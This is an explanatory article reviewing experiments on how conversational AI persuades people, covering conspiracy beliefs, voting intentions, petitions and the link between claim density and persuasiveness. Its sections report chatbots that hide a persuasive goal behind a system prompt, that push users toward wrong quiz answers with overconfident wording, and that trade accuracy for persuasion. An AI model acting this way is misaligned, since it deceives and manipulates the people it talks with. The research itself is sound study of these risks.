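# Persuasion by Conversational AI and How People Come to Trust It

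## Persuasion, trust and how experiments measure them

Persuasion by conversational AI is the use of a chatbot to change what a person believes, favours or does. Political scientists, psychologists, AI companies and governments study it, partly because one chatbot can talk with millions of people at once and whoever runs it can change what it argues for. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people talk with a chatbot for a few minutes and then answer questions about their views.

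A chatbot is a program that holds a written or spoken conversation. Current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. This training gives the model its fluency and most of its factual knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, which trains it to respond to questions and also sets its tone and what it refuses to do. Finally, whoever deploys the chatbot writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that the user usually never sees.

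The later stages matter a good deal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o of equal size that differed only in their fine-tuning. One moved people's opinions 3.5 points further than the other on a 100-point scale. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the newer release made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode to illustrate a common fear that companies could steer their users by altering a chatbot's prompt or training.

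### Beliefs, attitudes, intentions and actions

"Changing someone's mind" can mean several things. In the case of a petition for nuclear disarmament, thinking that a treaty would reduce the number of warheads is a belief, being in favour of the treaty is an attitude, planning to sign the petition is an intention, and signing it is an action.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured willingness to sign a petition separately from signing it. They first asked participants whether they wished to sign a real petition, then sent the willing ones to a separate website and counted only those who entered a name and email address and pressed the button. Talking with a persuasive chatbot raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type,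 the chatbot's effect on attitudes was almost uncorrelated with its effect on signing (0.05), although a moderate correlation could easily be missed with so few data points. The same study also found that a prompt asking for information about the issue nearly tripled the effect on attitudes but did not increase signatures further, so a result about attitudes is at best a rough guide to what people will do.

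### Persuasion and manipulation

Writers use "persuasion" in a narrow and a broad sense. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for changing minds by giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it for any influence on beliefs or behaviour that a person could in theory resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways that degrade a person's decision-making. The broad sense suits experiments better, since a shift on a rating scale looks the same whether the chatbot used rational persuasion or manipulation.

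Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. Subliminal advertising, if it worked, would bypass reason. Iago tricks Othello into false suspicions. A teenager who nags for a new phone applies pressure. A workable definition for chatbots combines the first two and counts influence as manipulation if it works by deceiving people or by bypassing their ability to weigh reasons. This leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which matter much more for someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night than for someone having a ten-minute argument about tax.

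Suppose a chatbot argues for a new airport using only true statements, but leaves out the noise and the cost. Each statement passes as rational persuasion on its own, but the whole argument may not, because someone who hears only the benefits can end up with a false picture of the balance. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts that selecting which accurate information to present might be manipulative. Much depends on what the listener thinks the speaker is doing. People expect a barrister or a campaign leaflet to present one side and know to look elsewhere for the other, but a user who has asked an assistant for an overview has no such warning. One-sidedness alone therefore does not settle whether an argument is manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues,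 2026) did not treat it as the mark of manipulation, and even the comparison group in its Google DeepMind experiments read cards that favoured one option.

A chatbot can make sound arguments while following a system prompt that tells it to win the user over and hide that goal. Researchers ran such a chatbot in the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). Its instructions named the stance to argue for, the method to use and the need to conceal the goal. Some philosophers would clearly count this as manipulation because they tie manipulation to hidden intent. They reason that people who do not know a speaker's goal may not think to resist. Akbulut and colleagues would agree, since they treat transparent goals as part of rational persuasion. It also fits the usage in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), where manipulation means influencing people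 without their full awareness or understanding.

However, the user still hears reasons and can weigh them, so the chatbot has not bypassed their judgement. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues requires exploited biases or misrepresented information, so it covers this case only if silence about the goal counts as misrepresentation. It probably should count when the chatbot presents itself as a neutral helper, because how closely a listener should examine a claim depends on why the speaker is making it, and the user has been misled about that.

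Rational persuasion and manipulation often occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. Manipulation can wrong a person even when it doesn't change what they believe or do, so Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative cues in a chatbot's messages separately from changes in belief and behaviour. They found that the number of cues did not consistently predict the size of those changes.

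### Trust, vigilance and reliance

Epistemic trust is the willingness to believe something because a given source says it. Epistemic vigilance is the mental processes people use to check a speaker and a message for reasons to doubt. Sperber, Clément and colleagues introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). They call vigilance the opposite of blind trust and compare it to the half-conscious attention that keeps pedestrians from colliding in a crowd.

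Reliance means acting on a source's output, whatever one thinks of the source. Someone who distrusts a chatbot but still catches the train it recommended has relied on it. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, but they can observe reliance directly, for example by recording whether people accept or reject advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes.

### The standard experiment

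*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design as most of this research. British participants first rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement, with a human persuader, or, in the control group, with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject. The persuasive conversations had a median length of six exchanges and 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating of people who had the persuasive conversation minus that of the control group.

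Random assignment is the main way these experiments isolate the effect of a conversation. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including traits nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes either from the conversation or from chance. The first rating makes the estimate more precise, because analysts can adjust for each person's starting view, and it identifies the people who began as opponents.

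Dropouts can make the groups in an experiment less comparable. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a condition, and there were signs that dropout rates differed between conditions. The researchers reran the analysis as if everyone who left had kept their initial opinion, and the main results held.

Half of the twelve topics in *DeliberationBench* (2026) concerned AI chatbots, and simply using one might change what a person thinks of them. The control group therefore also talked with the chatbot, but about travel. Comparison with this neutral chat shows the total effect of the persuasive conversation. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the comparison group read cards and never used a chatbot, so those results show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

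Without a control group, researchers can report only how far ratings moved between the first question and the second. This is weaker evidence of persuasion, because people may also change their answers after having time to think or because of something in the news. People with extreme first answers also tend to give milder ones the next time (regression to the mean), because part of the extremity came from a slip or a passing mood. *Changes in research competency of public health personnel*, an evaluation of a training programme in Thailand with no comparison group, acknowledges that its design could not rule out such effects.

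In the experiment with human persuaders, 48% of the people who initially opposed a statement supported it after talking with the AI, but some of them would have changed their minds anyway. The gap of 16.5 percentage points between the AI and the human persuaders is a safer figure, because opponents in both groups were equally likely to change their minds on their own.

### One shift in three units

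In a hypothetical experiment, two thousand people rate the statement "Bus travel should be free", and both halves of the sample start with an average of 42. The control group averages 45 after a neutral chat, and the other half averages 55 after a persuasive one. The persuaded group moved 13 points, but the control group moved three without any persuasion, so the effect is 10 points.

A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average. If it is 20 here, the effect is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5 standard deviations. Expressing effects this way lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. Researchers can also estimate how many people changed sides by comparing the share of each group that rated above the midpoint of 50. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 40% of the control group and 60% of the persuaded group are above it, a gain of 20 percentage points.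 This is a net gain, since a few people may have moved the other way.

The same 10 points can look quite different when opinion starts elsewhere or is less spread out:

| Invented case | Final averages (control, persuaded) | Standard deviation | Effect in points | Effect in standard deviations | Share above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided opinion | 45, 55 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 40% to 60% |
| Mostly opposed | 30, 40 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 16% to 31% |
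| Divided, little spread | 45, 55 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 31% to 69% |

Velez and colleagues report the effect of one conversation in three units, and the figure in percentage points sounds by far the largest. An openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no ballot, the shift was 21 percentage points.

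The term "percentage points" is easy to misread because researchers use it for different things. In the petition study, it means the share of people who signed. In many attitude experiments, it means points on the 0–100 agreement scale, so a ten-point effect does not mean that one person in ten switched sides. Simon compares a shift of that size to going from mildly opposing beer to feeling lukewarm about it.

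### How far to believe a number

A different sample would have given a slightly different result, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For the bus example, with 1,000 people in each group, the interval is 10 ± 1.96 × √(20²/1000 + 20²/1000), or roughly 8.2 to 11.8 points. With 50 people in each group, it would be roughly 2.2 to 17.8 points.

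An interval that includes zero means that the data are compatible with no effect. Researchers sometimes hope for this result, as when Velez and colleagues checked that the group about to have the conversation about basic income matched the control group. They found a difference of −0.009 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.055 to 0.037.

Preregistration means that researchers file a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they see the results. This makes it harder to try twenty analyses and report only the one that worked. A preregistered study can still contain unplanned analyses. Velez and colleagues preregistered their experiment but calculated the 21-point ballot figure in an unplanned analysis, which they label as such.

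Some doubts apply to nearly all of these experiments, however careful the statistics. Researchers pay the participants, many of whom they recruit through online platforms such as Prolific, so participants may give a chatbot more attention than they would at home. People who would never sign up for such a study may also respond differently. Participants answer the same question before and after an argument, so they can guess what the researchers hope to find and may change their answer out of politeness. A control group corrects for the effect of answering twice, but not for politeness, because its members hear no argument to agree with. Most studies also take the second rating within minutes of the last message. To learn whether the change lasts, researchers have to find the same people again weeks or months later.

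## How far one conversation with a chatbot moves beliefs

Talking with a chatbot for about ten minutes can change what people believe, whom they plan to vote for and whether they sign a petition. The size of the change depends heavily on the subject. In one set of experiments, chatbots moved preferences in an American presidential election by a point or two out of 100, and moved strong opponents of a drug law by about fifteen points. Some of the largest effects come from conversations about conspiracy theories, although many researchers had thought that no brief argument could durably change people's belief in them.

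### Conspiracy theories people already believe

Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced the design in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. A version of GPT-4 condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The chatbot then argued against the theory over several exchanges, responding to that evidence, and the participant rated the statement again. Across two experiments with 2,190 Americans, belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later.

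*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports that the two effects were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. Earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had mostly modest effects, which often shrank or vanished among committed believers.

The way belief was measured may have inflated the result. The rated statement often included the participant's own evidence, so someone who learned that a particular photograph was fake might give a lower rating to a statement mentioning it and still believe in the plot. Participants had also written out their reasons just before the first rating, which can itself unsettle a belief. *Just the Facts* tested both possibilities by repeating the design with 2,193 American adults in two experiments. One group rated a summary that left out their evidence, and another gave the first rating before explaining their reasons. The effect held in both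 groups. Only people who first rated their theory at 50 or above could take part, so some ratings would have fallen anyway through regression to the mean. To rule this out as the explanation, the second experiment included a control group that chatted about an unrelated subject.

That entry rule also makes the effects look larger when researchers express them in standard deviations. Because everyone started in the top half of the scale, the first ratings had a standard deviation of only 15.6, compared with 24.6 after the conversation. A 12-point drop would be 0.77 standard deviations using the first figure and 0.49 using the second.

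The samples are also limited. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, the researchers excluded 1,828 of the 3,988 people who started because they hadn't named anything that counted as a conspiracy theory. The results therefore describe people who are willing to tell a researcher about such a belief and discuss it for a quarter of an hour, and they probably leave out people who think the researchers are part of the conspiracy.

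### Theories about events a week old

A chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory in the days after a shooting has almost nothing to draw on, whereas for the moon landings it has decades of rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran the design after two shootings, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They began each study within about a week of the shooting and analysed 472 American adults in the first and 1,042 in the second, all of whom suspected a conspiracy. Half of the participants talked with a chatbot that argued against their theory. A quarter read a list of 15 sourced facts about the event, and the remaining quarter debated a chatbot about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

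Belief in the participant's own theory fell by 7.0 points more than in the cats-and-dogs group after the Trump shooting, and by 7.5 points more after the Kirk killing. These effects (0.38 and 0.37 standard deviations) are about the same size as the effect of one conversation about basic income in Velez and colleagues' experiment. The researchers found no reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats.

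The list of facts had an effect of only about one point. The conversation's effect was 5.6 points larger in one experiment and 6.5 points larger in the other. However, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes trials with 2,858 people in which searching the internet raised belief in true information and lowered belief in misinformation as much as conversations with a chatbot did. Searching and chatting may both work better than a fixed list because they let people pursue their own doubts, which the list may not address.

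After the Trump shooting, when facts were scarce, the chatbot devoted a smaller share of its sentences to evidence and reasoning than in conversations about older theories (9.7 percentage points less). It more often urged caution about what nobody yet knew, asked open questions and recommended credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the chatbot argued about that case much as it does about older theories. Trust in the official explanation rose by 5 points in the Kirk experiment but did not measurably change in the Trump experiment, when there was hardly any official explanation yet. Belief in a plot can evidently weaken without people becoming more confident in another explanation.

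The later study found smaller effects than the 2024 study, perhaps because the chatbot had less evidence or because the later study also admitted people with weaker suspicions. In the Trump experiment, participants whose answers were only possibly conspiratorial rated the likelihood of a cover-up at 48.5 on average, compared with 72.5 for the clear believers.

Uneven dropout is another weakness. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the debunking group before the end, compared with three in the cats-and-dogs group and none in the fact-list group. Costello and colleagues counted everyone who left as unmoved, then tested what would happen if the dropouts had distorted the result as badly as possible. Under this test, people's belief in their own theory still fell more in the debunking group than in the cats-and-dogs group in both experiments. The advantage over the fact list clearly held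 only in the Kirk experiment.

### What an average can hide

An average drop in belief doesn't show how many people stopped believing. Suppose 100 people all rate their belief in a conspiracy theory at 80, and after a conversation the average is 68. Perhaps everyone dropped by 12 points, in which case the whole group still believes the theory, only a little less firmly. Or perhaps 80 people dropped by 3 points and the other 20 by 48, to a rating of 32, in which case a fifth of the group has stopped believing it.

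If the theory is about a vaccine, a slight drop in everyone's confidence in the theory may not change anyone's behaviour, while 20 people who give it up entirely may get vaccinated.

The spread of the ratings helps distinguish the two cases. In the first, all 100 people still give the same rating, while in the second their ratings end up far apart, with a standard deviation of 18. In *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation rose from 15.6 to 24.6, which fits a pattern where some people move a long way and others hardly at all. This is weak evidence, though, because the entry rule excluded low ratings from the first measurement but not the second. A better test would compare the spread after a persuasive conversation with the spread in the control group, whose members had to pass the same entry rule.

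Conversations with similar average effects can differ in how often they change someone's belief by a large amount. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots could substantially raise or lower average belief in a conspiracy theory, but large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory than when it argued for it.

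Even with everyone's ratings, researchers cannot tell how much the conversation changed any one person's belief. Someone whose rating dropped by 48 points might have dropped by 10 after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats. Researchers can't test this by giving the same person both conversations, because the first could affect how the person responds to the second. Experiments can show how the effect differs between groups, such as supporters and opponents, and how the overall distribution of ratings shifts.

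### Voting intentions

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (firmly for one leading candidate) to 100 (firmly for the other). They then talked for about eight minutes with a chatbot that favoured one of the two candidates, chosen at random, and placed themselves on the scale again. They also said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day.

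| Election | Gap in preference, in points (95% interval) | Gap in share choosing each candidate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Each figure is the gap between people who talked with one candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the other's. Most other experiments instead compare a persuasive chat with a neutral one. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by half the gap, or about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the chatbot. The researchers also tested restricted versions, such as one that was not allowed to use facts.

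Americans probably moved less because they had already made up their minds. Their first answers, together with which chatbot they talked to, accounted for about 94% of the variation in their final answers, compared with 79% in the other two countries. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues found that Americans moved much more on a subject they had heard less about, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. Compared with a control group, a persuasive conversation moved strong opponents 14.8 points towards voting yes and strong supporters 5.6 points towards voting no. Among people without strong views, the gap between the two opposed chatbots was 22.7 points. These groups were small (99 strong opponents, for example), so the figures are uncertain, but even the low end of the uncertainty interval for strong opponents, 6 points, is twice the gap between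 the opposed chatbots in the presidential race.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes chatbots' effects on voters as several times those of typical political advertisements. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello also judges them larger than the effects of traditional political messages. These comparisons overstate the chatbots' advantage if they set the gap between two chatbots arguing for opposing sides against the effect of seeing an advertisement rather than none. In that case, the chatbot figures should first be halved, to about 5 points in Canada and Poland and little more than one point in the United States.

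A campaign would also have to consider how hard it is to get people's attention. An advertisement can reach someone during a break in a football match, whereas a chatbot needs several minutes of a voter's cooperation. Participants in these experiments had volunteered and, according to Nature Asia (2025), knew the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers did not observe anyone voting, as Gayo Avello points out, so the percentages describe intentions.

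### How long the change lasts

The 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories found that the change in belief did not fade over two months, but the change in candidate preferences in the American election did. Lin and colleagues surveyed their participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. In a simple comparison, the gap between the two groups had shrunk to about three quarters of a point, which was 26% of its original size and too small to distinguish from zero.

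The researchers preferred a different calculation, which they had preregistered in its basic form and which can detect smaller effects. It looks at whether the people who moved furthest on the day were still furthest from their starting point a month later:

follow-up change = a + b × immediate change + c × first rating

Both changes are measured from the first rating, and b is the fraction of the immediate change that remains. If someone moved 10 points towards Harris on the day and was still 3 points closer to her a month later, 30% of the change lasted. By this method, 34% of the change in preference remained (interval 23% to 44%). Counting everyone who did not return for the follow-up as having gone back to their old view lowers the estimate to a quarter.

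However, b counts any change that lasts, whether or not the chatbot caused it. A voter with a settled view of 60 might carelessly answer 50 the first time, then 60 after the conversation and 60 again a month later. The formula would treat this as a change that lasted in full, although the chatbot didn't change the voter's view. Lin and colleagues' method performed well on simulated data, but every immediate change in the simulations came from the conversation, so this problem could not arise. The one-third figure is therefore less certain than the effects measured on the day of the conversation.

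Costello and colleagues also used their follow-ups to test whether doubt about one conspiracy theory spreads to others. Two months after the first Trump shooting, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and 270 of the original believers answered questions about the new incident. Those who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth.

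The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger and preregistered, but its results were weaker. Among 872 people who returned, the conversation had made no measurable difference to beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but after adjusting for who had returned, the researchers found a difference of 2.3 points, which they could no longer distinguish from zero. A larger experiment in 2024 had found a similar drop of about 2.5 points in other conspiracy beliefs, so a small carry-over is plausible, though it is much smaller than the effect on the theory people discussed.

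### Petitions and donations

Persuasion can matter even if it fades, because a signature on a petition still counts after the signer loses enthusiasm. Hackenburg and colleagues ran petition experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which conversations averaging seven minutes increased signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. These increases match or exceed those in many earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers.

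Where participants had to give up money or effort, the effects were more modest. They gave an extra 8p, about a twentieth of a study bonus that was between 50p and £4. In a tedious task that raised 3p for the organisation with each click, they made 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, but this result disappeared when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. The chatbot had a larger effect on where the money went. At the end of the first study, participants could redirect the money they had raised to another charity, and those who had talked with the persuasive chatbot were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the organisation behind the petition. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for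 Save the Children.

In the second petition study, as in the first, the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was weak (0.18 across eight persuasion strategies) and could easily be due to chance.

A likely reason is that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already did. An opponent can come to view a cause much more favorably and still not sign, while a supporter may need only a reminder and a link. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, but Lin and colleagues found a similar one in the American election. Chatbots changed candidate preference mostly among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate, and made supporters about 2 points more likely to say they would turn out. The pattern did not hold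 consistently in Canada or Poland.

The second petition study tested a different chatbot strategy in each of its eight conditions. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it raised petition signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and asking them for a series of increasingly large commitments raised it by 20.6. A chatbot free to combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

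With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance would shift these estimates by a point or two, so the order in the middle of the ranking means little. If every strategy produces roughly 20 extra signatures per 100 people, the results also vary too little for a link with attitudes to be easy to detect, so the weak correlation does not establish that signatures and attitudes are unrelated.

All of these actions required little of people, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether a chatbot could have similar effects on more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or keeping to a diet.

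## Why chatbots out-persuade skilled people

Most of the experiments described so far compared a persuasive chatbot with no persuasion, so they cannot show whether a person would have done as well. When researchers first gave people and language models the same task, the two were about equally persuasive. By 2026, chatbots were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Researchers have considered four explanations: chatbots may tailor their arguments to the listener, answer objections as they come up, write in a more convincing style, or supply more information. For changes in attitude, the evidence points mainly to the amount of information, but it does not yet explain why more information persuades.

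### Early comparisons with people

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the language models and people were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favor (interval −0.05 to 0.09).

The individual results differed a lot, however, and about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than current models. Hölbling and colleagues also estimated the influence of model, format and subject together. Conversations did better than single messages, but GPT-3 models also did better than GPT-4 models, which is hard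 to believe. Fitting six coefficients to 12 data points can easily produce odd results, as the researchers themselves warn.

### Tailoring arguments to the listener

One of the seven studies suggested that GPT-4 could be more persuasive than people if it knew something about the person it was debating. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

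When GPT-4 had this profile, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than with an ordinary human opponent (interval 26% to 161%). If 40% of people would reach a given level of agreement after debating a human, about 55% would reach it after debating GPT-4 with the profile. Without the profile, GPT-4's advantage was 22%, but the interval of −16% to 77% includes zero. Human debaters did not measurably benefit from seeing the profile.

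Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such benefit. They ran experiments on immigration (1,862 Americans) and on the place of teachers' political views in schools (1,819). GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view using a generic message, a message tailored to the participant's background, a six-turn conversation in which it made arguments, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out the participant's own doubts. Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations clearly beat the generic message, and the interview was often the weakest method. GPT-4 also had the participant's background information in the conversation where it made arguments, so combining tailoring with interaction brought no clear gain either. The experiments could reliably detect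 differences of about two points, so they may have missed smaller ones.

A much larger test did find a small gain from personalisation. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's first rating and the reasons for it. They fine-tuned others on conversations that included personal details, or used such details to choose between possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

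Chance may have inflated the effect in the GPT-4 debates, since there were only 150 for each type of opponent. The format may also have made a profile unusually useful. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its points carefully. They suspect the profile changed which issues GPT-4 raised, because its writing style stayed much the same.

Another possibility is that these experiments tailored messages to the wrong traits. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring to someone's age or party makes little difference unless that trait matters to the person, and that tailoring to personality or moral values would work better. Some evidence supports this. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites experiments in which ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones,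 including their willingness to pay or donate. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a review of 57 studies in which personalised health leaflets and similar materials were better at changing behaviour. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told chatbots to connect the issue to the audience's core moral values, the chatbots persuaded less than when told only to be as persuasive as possible.

### Answering objections

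Even a chatbot with no profile of the user can adapt to what they write. This could explain why a conversation reduced belief in new conspiracy theories by about seven points, while a list of facts reduced it by about one. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points.

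These results seem to contradict those of Argyle and colleagues, but the two teams compared different things. In the American experiments, messages and conversations contained much the same core arguments. In the British ones, conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so participants probably read many more claims than would fit in 200 words. A fair test of interaction would use the same claims in the message and the conversation.

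In any case, interaction alone cannot explain why chatbots beat people in conversation, because people can answer objections too.

### Certainty, stories and listening

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, looked for an explanation in the wording of the arguments. Participants earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two choices per question. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Participants went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with people 59.9%. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% to 35.4%) than for right ones.

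Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and these statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its roughly eight-point lead. This is weak evidence that certainty persuades, because the researchers did not vary the wording at random and the words may accompany some other feature of Claude's writing. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used them even more often, yet overall it was no more persuasive than people. Claude's advantage started at 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. People who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers followed it less afterwards, so a confident tone may work best on someone who has not yet caught the speaker in an error.

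In their 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer of these words than people did, and that adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Certainty may matter more in a quiz than in an argument about public policy, because someone who has no idea of a quiz answer has little else to go on.

Broader persuasion techniques do not explain the lead either. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight prompts, including ones for storytelling, appeals to what other people think, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length before arguing. The prompt to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

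In 71% of the human conversations in the 2026 experiments, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and were 6.0 points less persuasive than AI.

### The number of claims

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "Bus fares rose by a tenth last year" counts, but "Buses matter to people" doesn't. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the claims in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

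Prompts that led the chatbot to make more claims also made it more persuasive. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight prompts the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers assigned the prompts at random, but this doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because asking for facts may also change a reply's length, structure or tone.

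The researchers compared prompting with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. They tried using a larger model trained with more computing power, and fine-tuning a model on successful conversations so that it would imitate them. They also trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, had the chatbot write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

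| Change to the chatbot | Gain in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 | Positive when fine-tuning was the same |
| A newer release of GPT-4o | 3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply with the best predicted score (open models) | 2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, could be zero | +4.9 |
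| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Personal information | 0.4 | Not reported |

Choosing the best of several replies made a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o release, so a persuader with little money would not need one of the largest models. The method helped much less, by about 0.6 points, with models that companies had already fine-tuned extensively.

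Changes that increased persuasion also tended to increase the number of claims, and claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions. But it cannot be the only factor. In the open models, choosing the best reply added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would explain about a third of a point of the 2.3-point gain. The selected replies probably contained more and better claims, or differed in ways not captured by counting claims.

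More persuasive chatbots were often less accurate. Overall, an AI fact-checker with web access rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when the prompt asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, chatbots made 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, and moved opinion by 15.9 points.

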